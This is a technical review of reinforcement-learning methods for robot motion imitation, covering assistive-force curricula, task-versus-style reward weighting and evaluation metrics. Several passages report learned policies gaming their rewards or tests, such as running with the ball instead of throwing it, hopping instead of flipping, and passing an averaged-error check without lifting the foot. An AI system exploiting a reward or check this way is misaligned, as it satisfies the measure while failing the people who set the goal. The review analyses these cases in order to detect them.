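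*Learning Motion Skills with Adaptive Assistive Curriculum Force in Humanoid Robots* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to choose the wrench applied to the pelvis of a simulated Unitree G1. This network receives information that the robot's own policy lacks, such as terrain shape and ground friction.

The limits on the assistive force are low enough from the start that it can steady the robot but not support its weight of about 340 N. For walking, the limits are 40 N in each horizontal direction and 10 N vertically. For the jump and flight of a backflip, the vertical limit is 100 N.

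When the helper uses less than half of the available force, the program lowers the limits by 20%. It also lowers them once the robot has learned the skill. (The published rule raises the limits if the force exceeds them by half, but a force within the limits can never do that.) A bonus for using little force begins when the robot reaches 80% of its training target:

bonus = 2 × exp(−2‖F‖/‖limit‖)

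Unlike Yuan and Kitani's bonus, this one is steepest at zero force, so removing the last few newtons still clearly increases it. It also depends on the force as a share of the limit, so the same force lowers it more as the limit shrinks.

Cao and colleagues also switch off each part of the wrench at random with a probability of 20%, so the robot has to manage without some of the help throughout training.

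In the walking task, the robot reached the hardest terrain after about 4,000 training rounds with the assistive force, compared with about 10,000 without it. The force had fallen below 0.1 N by round 7,000, so the robot was walking unaided before the ordinary method reached the hardest terrain. In the backflip task, the success rate rose above 90%. The walking and dancing policies worked on a real G1, where there is no assistive force, but Cao and colleagues did not try the backflip on a real robot.

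The force took longer to disappear in the dancing task without random switching, which suggests that the robot had come to depend more on the force. The force also disappeared more slowly in the walking task when the helper had no terrain information. All versions in each comparison used the same random seed, so the curves do not show how much results vary between runs.

### Alternating between help and practice

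*WARL* (Yoneda, Kawaharazuka and Okada, 2026) allows much larger forces. Its wrench can reach 1,000 N on four-legged robots weighing 15 and 18 kg, which is more than five times the weight of the heavier robot. The robots learn to jump over obstacles and perform flips in simulation, but they have no reference motion to imitate, so the results are only indirect evidence about tracking.

A wrench this strong makes exploration much easier. When random commands moved only the joints, the robots stayed within about a meter of their starting point for 10 seconds. With random forces of up to 500 N, some traveled more than 10 m.

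Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the robot learns to control its joints and the wrench together, and the program saves the wrenches from successful attempts. In the second, the program replays a typical saved sequence at 80% strength while only the joint policy learns. After each pair of phases, the program multiplies the maximum wrench by 0.8, so the maximum falls below 1% of its original strength after about 21 repetitions.

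In a task with a 0.5 m hurdle, the policy reached a success rate close to 100% within about 100 training rounds using the assistive wrench, but learning to work without it took about 2,000. Early in training, the wrench largely carried the robot over the hurdle, and the policy learned little more than to lift the feet out of the way.

Yoneda and colleagues tested what happened on the hurdle when they removed parts of the method:

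- **No separate practice phase:** only 3 of 10 training runs succeeded. The policies still depended on the wrench, and success tended to fall as the last of it disappeared.
- **No penalty for using the wrench:** training eventually succeeded, but performance dropped more sharply at each switch to the practice phase.
- **No wrench at all:** success stayed low throughout.

Gradually reducing the assistive force is therefore not always enough. The robot also needs time to adapt to each reduction, and penalizing the force during training leaves it with less to unlearn.

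An assistive wrench can affect the robot's motion even after it is removed. In one task, the robot had to cross a 1.4 m gap containing two small footholds, but it learned to jump the whole gap instead of using them. Yoneda and colleagues think this happened because the wrench dominated exploration, since a robot that a strong force can throw across a gap does not need to learn careful steps.

The jump works without help, so it is a legitimate solution to that task. It could be a fault if the policy were meant to imitate a clip of someone stepping across, because a leap has different contacts. A tracking reward would penalize the difference, but a policy that first learned to leap might stay in that local optimum. *ZEST* reduces this risk by directing the wrench toward the reference motion, so the help does not favor a different motion.

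## Weighting task reward against style reward

A policy may depart from the reference motion even when the body can perform it, because the task often calls for something else. A robot that has to reach 3 m/s cannot do it with the slow walk in its clips. Most systems settle such conflicts by adding the two rewards:

total reward = w_task × task reward + w_style × style reward

The weights act as an exchange rate. Giving up some style increases the total whenever

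w_task × task gained > w_style × style lost

and giving up some of the task pays in the opposite case. With AMP's weights of 0.5 and 0.5, one unit of task reward makes up for one unit of style. *DeepMimic* gives imitation a weight of 0.7 and the task 0.3, so the policy needs 2.3 units of task reward to replace each unit of imitation reward.

### The weight at which the gait flips

Suppose the dataset consists mostly of walking. The body can walk at up to 1.5 m/s and earn a style reward of 0.75, or run at any commanded speed and earn only 0.2. The task reward is the one Peng and colleagues used for AMP:

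task reward = exp(−0.25 × (commanded speed − actual speed)²)

Running always costs 0.55 in style, but the task reward it gains depends on the command. If the two weights add up to 1, the two gaits earn the same total when

w_task = style lost / (style lost + task gained)

| Commanded speed | Task reward for walking | Task gained by running | Task weight at which running wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.94 | 0.06 | above 0.90 |
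| 3 m/s | 0.57 | 0.43 | above 0.56 |
| 4 m/s | 0.21 | 0.79 | above 0.41 |
| 5 m/s | 0.05 | 0.95 | above 0.37 |

With equal weights, the best policy walks at commanded speeds up to about 3.3 m/s and runs above that. To make it run at 3 m/s, an engineer has to raise the task weight to about 0.6, which also reduces the penalty for every other departure from the clips.

The policy can also end up between the two gaits. Suppose the style reward peaks at 1.5 m/s and falls with speed along the same curve as the task reward. At a command of 3 m/s, moving at 2.25 m/s earns a total of 0.87, while moving at either 1.5 or 3 m/s earns 0.78. At a command of 5 m/s, the halfway speed of 3.25 m/s earns 0.47, while either 1.5 or 5 m/s earns about 0.52. Small conflicts between the rewards therefore tend to produce a blend that fully satisfies neither, while large conflicts tend to make the policy satisfy one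 at the expense of the other.

The ratio of the weights also limits how far the best policy's style reward can fall below another policy's. If some policy earns an average style reward of 0.8 and a task reward of 0.5, the best policy can earn at most 0.5 more on the task. With *DeepMimic*'s weights, that gain offsets a style loss of at most 0.21, so the best policy's style reward is at least 0.59. With equal weights, it could be as low as 0.3. This limit holds only if episodes are equally long and the reward functions stay fixed, but AMP's style reward changes during training.

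### Why the rate drifts

In adversarial training, the task and style weights stay fixed while the discriminator's scores change. The next table applies AMP's reward formula to three possible discriminators, again at a command of 3 m/s, where running gains 0.43 in task reward.

| Discriminator | Score for walking | Score for running | Style lost by running | Better gait at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
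| Rejects all of the policy's motion | −1 | −1 | 0 | Running |
| Separates the gaits clearly | 0 | −1 | 0.75 | Walking |
| Separates them weakly | 0 | −0.5 | 0.31 | Running |

The better gait changes twice even though the reward weights stay the same. A discriminator might go through all three states in one training run, first because the policy's early motion is easy to recognize, and later because a gradient penalty or slow learning flattens the discriminator's scores.

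The rate also depends on the policy's behavior. A gait earns less style reward when the policy overuses it, and the task's commands affect which gait it overuses. Peng and colleagues note that a motion prior may therefore depend on the task, even though the discriminator receives no information about the task.

How far the rate drifts on humanoids is unclear. Diwan and colleagues' measurements of AMP's unstable rewards did not cover trades with a task.

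The drift complicates training with algorithms that reuse old experience. Lessa, Boukheddimi and Kirchner (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning*, combined AMP with one such algorithm on a simulated robot dog. They plan to favor recent experience, partly because the AMP reward changes during training. With the same reward weights, their version earned somewhat more task and style reward on average than one trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Only the task rewards are directly comparable, because the style rewards came from different discriminators. If both rewards can rise together, the PPO policy had not yet reached the point where it had to trade one for the other.

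### Task performance depends on the clips

Peng and colleagues trained AMP characters to follow a commanded direction and speed, using a different style dataset each time. The maximum return is 1, and each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Style dataset | Commanded speed | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, jogging and running | 1 to 5 m/s | 0.90 |
| Running only | 1 to 5 m/s | 0.63 |
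| Walking only | 1 to 5 m/s | 0.46 |
| Zombie walk | 1 m/s | 0.94 |
| Stealthy walk | 1 m/s | 0.89 |

A narrow style reduces reward only where it conflicts with the task. The policy with only walking clips kept walking when commanded to move at running speed. Its return is about what a character would earn if it followed every command up to 1.1 m/s and never went faster. Adding running clips to the dataset removes this conflict, because running then earns both the task and style rewards. The zombie walk also did well, since a slow shuffle is fast enough for a command of 1 m/s.

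The exchange rate explains only part of the walking result. Suppose good walking earns a style reward of 0.75 and running, which is absent from the data, earns none. At equal weights, walking at 1.1 m/s then earns more than running accurately for commands up to about 3.5 m/s. At 5 m/s, walking earns a total of 0.39 per step and an accurate run would earn 0.50, so the policy was probably stuck in a local optimum at the highest speeds. It had no running clips to start episodes from, and the task reward gave it little incentive to speed up, since going from 1.1 to 1.2 m/s raises that reward by only 0.005 when the command is 5 m/s.

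In another experiment, the character had to walk in a commanded direction while raising one hand to a commanded height. No clip showed both at once.

| Style dataset | Return for walking | Return for raising the hand |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and waving | 0.885 | 0.891 |
| Walking only | 0.945 | 0.306 |
| Waving only | 0.683 | 0.949 |

The policy trained on both kinds of clip scored about 0.06 lower on each part of the task than the specialist. It still moved unnaturally at times, especially when the hand had to be high. The policy trained only on waving clips followed the commanded direction with a clumsy shuffle, because its dataset contained no better way to travel.

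### Throwing and kicking

In *DeepMimic*, Peng and colleagues removed each reward in turn from two tasks. In one, the character had to hit a target 2.5 to 3.5 m away with a ball while imitating a baseball pitch. In the other, it had to hit a nearby target with its foot while imitating a spin-kick. The table gives the success rate over 100 trials.

| Task | Both rewards | Imitation only | Task only |
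|---|---|---|---|
| Throw | 75% | 5% | 93% |
| Kick | 99% | 19% | 55% |

The policy trained only on the throwing task ran to the target with the ball instead of throwing it. The task reward measures how close the ball gets to the target, whether or not it is thrown, so running scores well. At these weights, adding the imitation reward made the policy pitch the ball but lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points.

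For the kick, the imitation reward raised the success rate by 44 points. The clip shows a way of getting a foot to the right height, which unguided trial and error may not find. Someone who cared only about success rates would therefore drop the imitation reward in one task and keep it in the other. Most of the paper's figures come from single training runs, but both differences in success rate are much larger than chance variation over 100 trials would explain.

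### Style rewards on a robot dog

Escontrela and colleagues applied AMP, which was developed for animation, to a real four-legged robot, the A1. They weighted the style reward at 0.65 and the task reward at 0.35. Their reference data were only 4.5 seconds of a German shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning. The trained robot paced at 0.8 m/s and trotted at 1.7 m/s, and it used less energy per meter than a robot trained with the long hand-written reward.

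The task-only policy vibrated, but in simulation it tracked speed more accurately than the policy whose motion was gentle enough for a real robot.

The effect of the task reward depends on its shape as well as its weight. Escontrela and colleagues gave the task a lower weight than Peng and colleagues did in AMP, but they computed the speed score as exp(−error), without squaring the error. An error of 0.1 m/s lowers this score by 9.5%, compared with 0.25% for the squared version in AMP. Small speed errors can therefore reduce the total reward more on the robot dog.

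Scales inside the task reward have a similar effect. Lessa and colleagues report weights of 0.6 for imitation and 0.4 for the task, but they also list a scale of 240 for following the speed command and a coefficient of 2 for the AMP reward. An engineer can learn little from a ratio such as 60 to 40 without knowing how much each reward varies between good and bad motion.

### A weight sweep on a costumed humanoid

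Flores Alvarez and colleagues varied the style coefficient for their costumed robot, training policies with five random seeds at each setting. They scored style with their baseline discriminator, and scores closer to zero are better. The safety score covers hard foot impacts, foot angle and foot height, which all matter for the robot's protective covers.

| Style coefficient | Task | Safety | Style |
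|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.754 | 0.720 | −0.420 |
| 0.5 | 0.749 | 0.715 | −0.412 |
| 0.7 | 0.738 | 0.696 | −0.372 |
| 0.9 | 0.742 | 0.679 | −0.378 |

Safety fell steadily as the coefficient rose, while style improved up to 0.7 and then leveled off. Flores Alvarez and colleagues read this as a trade between robust performance and style. The direction is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Safety fell by 0.041 in total, and the reported spread at each setting is about 0.11. (The printed averages for 0.5 and 0.7 also appear to have been swapped.)

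Changing the safety weight had a larger effect. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.2 reduced the safety score from about 0.70 to 0.57 and slightly improved the style score. The score for following speed commands hardly moved in either sweep, so on this robot, style seems to compete more with protecting the feet than with following those commands. An engineer who looked only at the task score might conclude that more style has no downside.

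### Separate value functions and normalized advantages

*CWI* (Ge, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a full-size humanoid, the LimX Oli, to walk and squat while its arms follow recorded motion. It divides the rewards into three groups: following walking and height commands, tracking the upper body, and style. Each group has its own value function, as in AdaMimic.

For each command, the program computes how far each group's reward exceeded the prediction, called the advantage, and normalizes these advantages before adding them:

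total advantage = Σ w × (advantage − average) / spread

The average and spread come from the current batch of experience. Suppose a command earns 0.4 more task reward than expected and 0.1 less style reward. With equal weights, a plain sum gives +0.3, so training makes the command more likely. But if both advantages average zero across the batch, with a spread of 0.8 for task and 0.1 for style, the normalized sum is 0.4/0.8 − 0.1/0.1 = −0.5, and training makes the command less likely.

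Normalization changes how much task reward makes up for a given loss of style reward, because it divides each weight by the current spread of the corresponding reward. If the discriminator's scores flatten until all style differences are a tenth as large, the spread shrinks by the same factor, so style keeps its influence. But when all of the policy's motion has nearly the same style, the remaining differences may be mostly noise, and normalization enlarges them.

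The table shows what happened when Ge and colleagues removed parts of the method. Style distance measures how far the motion is from the reference clips after allowing for small differences in timing.

| Version | Speed error | Turning error | Hand position error | Style distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.100 m/s | 0.183 rad/s | 42.9 mm | 0.452 rad |
| One value function | 0.099 m/s | 0.199 rad/s | 55.5 mm | 0.520 rad |
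| No style reward | 0.125 m/s | 0.242 rad/s | 42.9 mm | 1.413 rad |

With a single value function, hand error rose by 29% and style distance by 15%, while speed error stayed the same. The full method improved hand accuracy and style without worsening speed tracking, which suggests that the policy learned better rather than trading one reward for another. The comparison does not separate the effect of the value functions from that of the normalization, and Ge and colleagues do not report variation between training runs.

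In *CWI*, removing the style reward tripled the style distance, caused frequent foot slips, and made the robot follow speed commands less accurately. Hand error did not change. The discriminators receive only lower-body measurements, so moving the hands to a new position does not directly reduce the style reward. Restricting the discriminators' input in this way removed the conflict between hand position and style, so the reward weights did not have to balance the two.

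### Changing the weights during training

Engineers could also change the weights during training, for example by raising the style weight whenever the discriminator's scores flatten. *DAMP* attributes part of its robustness to "dynamic reward interpolation" between task and style, but it gives no schedule or rule for changing the weights, and its formula is the ordinary weighted sum.

Its experiments also do not test whether changing the weights helps, because they compare the full method with a version that has no style reward. Without the style reward, the average terrain level the simulated robot reached fell from 5.76 to 4.74 on stairs and from 5.89 to 4.32 on rough ground. Human-like motion helped the robot cross difficult terrain, just as the spin-kick clip helped the character hit its target.

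*DAMP* also shows how a small design choice can alter the exchange rate. Its discriminator trains toward scores of +½ and −½ instead of AMP's +1 and −1. Under AMP's reward formula, motion at those two targets would earn 0.94 and 0.44, a difference of 0.5 instead of 1. The same style weight would then buy about half as much style. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out the square and gives more reward to motion that the discriminator rejects, which is probably a misprint.)

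### Adding an agile teacher

Ma, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *StyleLoco*, reduce the conflict by giving the policy a second source of examples. They first train a teacher policy for the Unitree H1 humanoid with hand-written rewards, so that it is agile but need not look human. A new policy then learns with two discriminators, one trained on the teacher's motion and one on human clips:

total reward = task + w_teacher × teacher style + w_data × human style

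The human clips have a gap in speed between about 2.1 and 2.4 m/s. At a command of 2.2 m/s, a policy trained on the clips alone may have to choose between obeying the command and matching the data. The teacher can move at that speed, so its discriminator still rewards suitable motion. The teacher was trained only up to 3.5 m/s, and above that speed the fast human clip provides the examples.

| Version | Reward for following speed | Steps survived | Energy use |
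|---|---|---|---|
| One discriminator, human clips only | 4.23 | 813 | 0.065 |
| One discriminator, clips and teacher together | 4.67 | 824 | 0.093 |
| Copying the teacher's commands, plus a style discriminator | 5.06 | 827 | 0.079 |
| *StyleLoco* | 5.49 | 847 | 0.081 |

*StyleLoco* followed speed commands best, with a reward 30% higher than the version that used only human clips. Separate discriminators for the human clips and the teacher's motion also worked better than one trained on both. With a single discriminator, a policy can earn style reward by moving like the teacher all the time, but with two, it loses the human part of the reward when its motion differs from the clips.

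Ma and colleagues judge naturalness from pictures rather than measuring it, so it is unclear how much, if at all, the better speed tracking made the motion less natural. The clips-only version used less energy, which hints at some loss. They also describe a trade-off between style and accuracy when the robot learns to limp from human data. They handle it by adjusting the discriminators' weights by hand, so separating agility from naturalness has given engineers one more weight to set.

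### Legitimate trades and exploits

A compromise in style is legitimate if the designers, after comparing the motion with the alternatives, would accept what the policy gave up for what it gained. The costumed robot can lose a little human likeness to protect its covers, and a robot dog can follow its speed command slightly less accurately to avoid shaking itself apart. If the designers would have preferred a different balance, the weights do not match their priorities and should be changed. The same applies when the policy ignores some of the clips because doing so earns it enough task reward to outweigh the lost style reward.

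Exploitation is different because the reward does not accurately measure what the policy gave up. If the discriminator cannot detect foot sliding, for example, raising the style weight does not discourage a robot from sliding its feet to keep up with a speed command. The character that ran with the ball exploited the task reward in the same way, since that reward did not depend on whether it threw the ball. The imitation reward corrected this behavior because a tracking formula scores a run very differently from a pitch.

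Raising the style weight can help tell the two cases apart. If both reward functions are fixed, a higher style weight can never lower the best policy's style reward. If the motion looks worse to viewers as its style reward rises, that points to a fault in the style reward. The test is less reliable while the discriminator is still training, because its scores may have changed for other reasons.

Some faults should carry a penalty too large for any realistic task reward to offset. *DAMP* subtracts 50 for each collision, while perfect speed tracking earns 1.2 per step, so one collision cancels more than 40 steps of perfect tracking. Ending the episode, as spacetime bounds do, is even stricter.

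## Measurements that reveal or hide exploitation

Engineers can only penalize faults they have noticed, and the training reward is a poor way to detect them, because a policy that exploits the reward can score as well as one that moves properly. The humanoid that held its waist twisted had a higher logged reward than the corrected version, and the backflip policy that only hopped earned 92% of the return of the one that flipped.

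The same problem affects any other measurement used to guide training. Bora points out that a program that makes the task harder whenever average error is low enough selects for policies with low average error, whether or not they have the skill. A useful test therefore needs measurements that played no part in training.

### Pose and speed errors

An AMP policy is not synchronized with the reference clip, so it can be a quarter of a second ahead and still reproduce the motion perfectly. The two motions must therefore be aligned in time before pose error is computed. Dynamic time warping does this by pairing their frames in order, sometimes matching one frame to several, to minimize the total distance between paired frames.

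The aligned error detects a missing skill, because a body that shuffles through a front-flip has no upside-down frames to pair with those in the clip. But a kick at half speed with the right poses has an error of zero. The error also doesn't measure sliding across the floor, and averaging over joints hides the failure of a single limb. In the earlier example of a walker with one motionless arm, the wrist is off by about 15 cm on average and the elbow by 8 cm, which adds only 2 cm to the error when averaged over a dozen joints.

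Joint-velocity error detects slow or trembling motion. A one-degree tremor at ten cycles a second barely changes the pose, but it changes joint speeds by up to 1.1 rad/s. Engineers have to compute joint speeds before aligning the motions, because stretching time would alter the speeds. Joint-velocity error does not detect a steady offset. If the clip's waist is still, a robot that holds its waist at the 45° limit has no speed error there.

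*Assessing Similarity Measures for the Evaluation of Human-Robot Motion Correspondence* (Dietzel and Martin, 2024) compared four time-warping measures with human ratings. Twelve dancers, choreographers and engineers watched a robot arm imitate human movements under four trained models. Two of the measures favored the same kind of model as the raters did. But the models' average ratings for how well the robot replicated the movement ranged only from 2.5 to 2.7 out of 5, while their averages for smoothness ranged from 2.4 to 3.3, so the two measures' agreement with the raters may have had little to do with similarity.

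### How an average hides one joint

Bora calculates how large an error an average can hide. Suppose one of n joints misses its target by e during a fraction ρ of the motion, and no other error exceeds ε. Then

average error ≤ ρe/n + ε

A test that requires the average to be below τ will therefore accept every such failure with

e < n(τ − ε)/ρ

If a test averages error over ten joints and the whole motion, with a threshold of 0.25 rad, one joint can be off by up to 8.3 rad for 30% of the motion and still pass, provided other errors are negligible. Because 8.3 rad is more than a full turn, the test cannot reject any physically possible failure of that joint lasting that long.

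This happened in Bora's leg-lift training. The lifting hip missed its target by 59° (1.03 rad), but by the formula it added only about 0.03 rad to the logged average, which was 0.06 to 0.07 rad. The program raised the target height seven times, each time about as soon as its rate limit allowed, and never held the policy back. Bora recommends logging how often such a test blocks an advance, because a test that always passes gives no information about skill. Checking for falls did not reveal the problem either, because the robot stayed upright by keeping both feet on the floor.

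Bora's replacement measures the largest error at any moment among the joints that the motion moves. This would have revealed the hip error immediately. But the peak can be too sensitive, since one bad frame can give a poor score to a good performance, such as the real Atlas's handstand. Reporting how long each joint stays outside its tolerance helps distinguish a brief departure from a neglected joint.

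### Contacts and slipping feet

A contact predicate is a yes-or-no test of what touches what. For the leg lift, Bora requires the raised foot to carry less than 1 N for a minimum share of the swing and to reach a minimum height. A robot that keeps both feet on the ground fails this test no matter how small its joint errors are.

The thresholds have to be attainable. Bora at first required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the swing, but playing the reference through the joint controllers kept it there for only about 30% at half the lift height, compared with 59% at full height. Bora now sets each threshold no higher than this playback can reach.

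A test detects only the event it describes. A hop leaves the ground just as a backflip does, so a backflip test must also check how far the pelvis rotates. Similarly, a contact test doesn't detect foot sliding, because a sliding foot still touches the ground.

Measuring the horizontal speed of weight-bearing feet detects foot sliding. This speed is also zero when a robot stands still, so an engineer has to read it together with the distance traveled.

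Low foot skating is weak evidence that a motion looks good overall. *PP-Motion* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested how often simple physical measures matched human viewers' choices between two motions, using motions from generators that do not simulate physics. The foot-skating measure matched viewers' choices on 52% of pairs in one dataset and 57% in another, where guessing would give 50%. Measures of floating and of feet sinking into the floor did about as badly. These measures can identify particular faults, but viewers evidently responded to much else.

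### The share of clips reproduced

A low average error can also hide entire groups of clips that a policy cannot perform. *HumanTracker* (Liu, Qi et al., 2026) tested four general tracking policies on a simulated humanoid and reported results for each family of motion. The best, Humanoid-GPT, completed 94% of everyday motions, 87% of highly dynamic ones and 97% of those involving interaction with objects or surroundings, but only 33% of motions on the ground, such as kneeling and rolling. Its overall rate, weighted by the number of clips in each family, is about 91% because ground motions make up only 7% of the collection. With the same weighting, another policy, TWIST2, would have an overall rate of about 68% without completing any ground motions.

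The definition of completion also matters. Here a run failed if the pelvis, an ankle or a wrist was more than 25 cm too high or too low, or if the pelvis was turned more than 1 rad from the reference. A body that drifted sideways, or held an arm out at the right height but in the wrong direction, could still complete the clip.

A policy trained with a style reward has no assigned clip to complete, so an engineer has to count the clips it uses in each situation.

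### Results that the test itself creates

During training, the program adds random noise to the policy's commands. In Bora's logs from this noisy policy, foot height was 61% to 69% of the target. Without noise, the same policy did not lift the foot at all. The noise was about 40° on the ankle targets, enough to tip a foot carrying about 360 N onto its toe and raise the foot's center of mass. Collecting more samples would only have measured this effect more precisely. Bora's remedy is to test without noise and count height only while the foot carries less than 1 N.

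The timing of a test can also create false results. In one of Bora's tests, all the simulated robots started together and were pushed after the same delay, so they were all at the same point in their stride. When the push came from one side, 88% fell at 0.5 m/s but only 50% at 2.0 m/s. When Bora spread the pushes randomly over one second, the fall rate while walking rose with the size of the push, from 3% to 47%.

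Ending an episode at failure also distorts the average error. Suppose a body is 5 cm off for two seconds, then falls and is 100 cm off for the remaining eight. Its average error is 5 cm if measurement stops at the fall and 81 cm over the whole clip.

*From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) introduces GenMimic, a policy that makes a Unitree G1 robot imitate people in AI-generated videos. A run succeeds if the robot neither falls nor strays more than 0.5 m from the reference position. The paper reports average errors both up to the point of failure and over the whole clip with no termination. Global error includes the robot's position in the room, while local error compares only the pose.

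| Policy | Success | Global error until failure | Global error, whole clip | Local error until failure | Local error, whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMT | 4.3% | 23.8 cm | 132.3 cm | 4.6 cm | 6.8 cm |
| TWIST, robot version | 7.5% | 24.2 cm | 98.1 cm | 5.2 cm | 7.1 cm |
| GenMimic, robot version | 29.8% | 24.5 cm | 62.5 cm | 6.0 cm | 6.8 cm |
| TWIST, simulator version | 2.7% | 25.7 cm | 121.0 cm | 6.6 cm | 7.8 cm |
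| BeyondMimic | 23.8% | 23.3 cm | 36.9 cm | 10.2 cm | 5.6 cm |
| GenMimic, simulator version | 86.8% | 16.6 cm | 20.5 cm | 6.7 cm | 6.8 cm |

The first three policies use only information available to a real robot. Measured until failure, GMT has the smallest global error of the three and GenMimic the largest, although they are nearly tied. Measured over the whole clip, the order reverses and GMT's error is more than twice GenMimic's, because the 0.5 m limit no longer removes most of GMT's worst frames. GMT's local error stays small, so its poses are often reasonable but in the wrong place.

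Termination sometimes raises a policy's measured error instead of lowering it. BeyondMimic's local error is smaller over the whole clip than with termination, perhaps because its terminated runs are short and consist mostly of an unsettled start.

When error is measured over a whole clip, the global error after a fall depends on how far the reference travels, so falling early in a long walk raises it more than falling while waving. The paper treats success rate as the most reliable indicator, partly because the generated videos are noisy. *Before the Body Moves* (2026), which generates humanoid motion from text, also warns that quality measured only on successful motions must be read together with the success rate.

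### What people notice

Human viewers can detect faults that nobody thought to measure. For *HumanTracker*, six doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics compared 6,000 pairs of five-second videos, each pair showing two policies following the same reference. They checked first for falls, then for jitter, foot sliding, consistent walking and naturalness. Liu and colleagues also trained a network, HumanScore, to predict the researchers' choices from simulator data.

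*Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) collected similar choices for motion generated without physics and trained its own network, MotionCritic. The table shows how often each measurement favored the motion people preferred. The two studies define some of the measurements differently.

| Measurement | Tracking policies | Motion generators |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on human choices | 91% | 85% |
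| Joint-velocity error | 84% | Not tested |
| Joint error | 80% | 63% |
| Foot or ground contact | 79% | 72% |
| Jerk (abruptness of movement) | 72% | 65% |
| Acceleration | 69% | 64% |

Joint error probably works better for tracking than for generation because the reference is the motion the policy is meant to perform. When a generator is asked for "a jump", the recorded jump is only one of many good answers. Even in tracking, joint error differs from the viewers' judgments in about one comparison in five. HumanScore's lead was measured on new motions but with the same four policies and group of annotators, so it may be smaller with others.

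*DisCoRD* (2024), another study of generated motion, found that people's rankings of naturalness had a correlation of only 0.18 with joint position error and 0.48 with a measure based on jerk.

HumanScore matched human judgments more often as its input grew from one second to five, because sliding, drift and recovery take time to become visible. This result may be relevant to AMP-type discriminators, which usually receive only a fraction of a second of motion, but these studies do not test AMP's discriminator against human judgment.

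A separate discriminator can at least score several policies on the same scale. In *Learning Physics-Based Full-Body Human Reaching and Grasping from Brief Walking References* (2025), a discriminator trained on recorded walking gave real motion a score of 0.892 and an AMP policy's motion 0.516. It clearly separated the two, but the scores do not show whether a person would notice or mind the difference.

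Human viewers can also miss physical errors. Zhao and colleagues found that viewers preferred some motions even though a simulated body fell over when attempting them. For each motion, they trained a policy to find the closest version that a simulated body could perform, and measured physical error as the distance between the two. MotionCritic agreed well with human choices but correlated only weakly with this measure (0.33 on one dataset and 0.15 on another). The measure is imperfect, since the policy may fail to find the closest version. Viewers also cannot see forces, so a cartwheel steadied by a residual root force may look flawless.

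A network trained on human choices is no longer an independent test once it is used as a reward. Fine-tuning a motion generator with MotionCritic as the reward raised the generator's average score from −1.64 to 3.45 over 700 steps, but accuracy, which measures whether the motion matches the requested action, fell from 98% to 92%. Viewers still rated the later motions as better, so the motions had become more natural even though fewer showed the requested action. The MotionCritic paper advises using the network for training or for evaluation, but not both. Liu and colleagues restrict HumanScore to evaluation for the same reason.

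Asking viewers two separate questions can distinguish faithfulness from naturalness. *LYRIC* (2026), a study of characters that handle objects, had 14 people choose the motion most faithful to the reference and, separately, the most natural one. The videos had anonymous letter labels, reassigned at random for every trial, and viewers could reject all the videos.

### A short test procedure

1. Play the reference through the joint controllers and set thresholds that this playback can reach. If it falls because nothing corrects its balance, use a policy known to perform the motion.
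2. Turn off exploration noise and any assistive or residual force. Vary the timing of pushes between robots.
3. Run every clip to its end. Report completion for each kind of motion, with errors both until failure and over the whole clip.
4. For each joint, record the peak error, the time spent outside tolerance and the speed error. Also record the pelvis's position in the room and the speed of weight-bearing feet.
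5. Test for the event that defines the skill, such as an unloaded foot or a full rotation.
6. Show people unlabeled videos in random order, and ask about fidelity and naturalness separately. Include episodes with a high training reward but a poor result in steps 3 to 5, since exploitation is most likely there.
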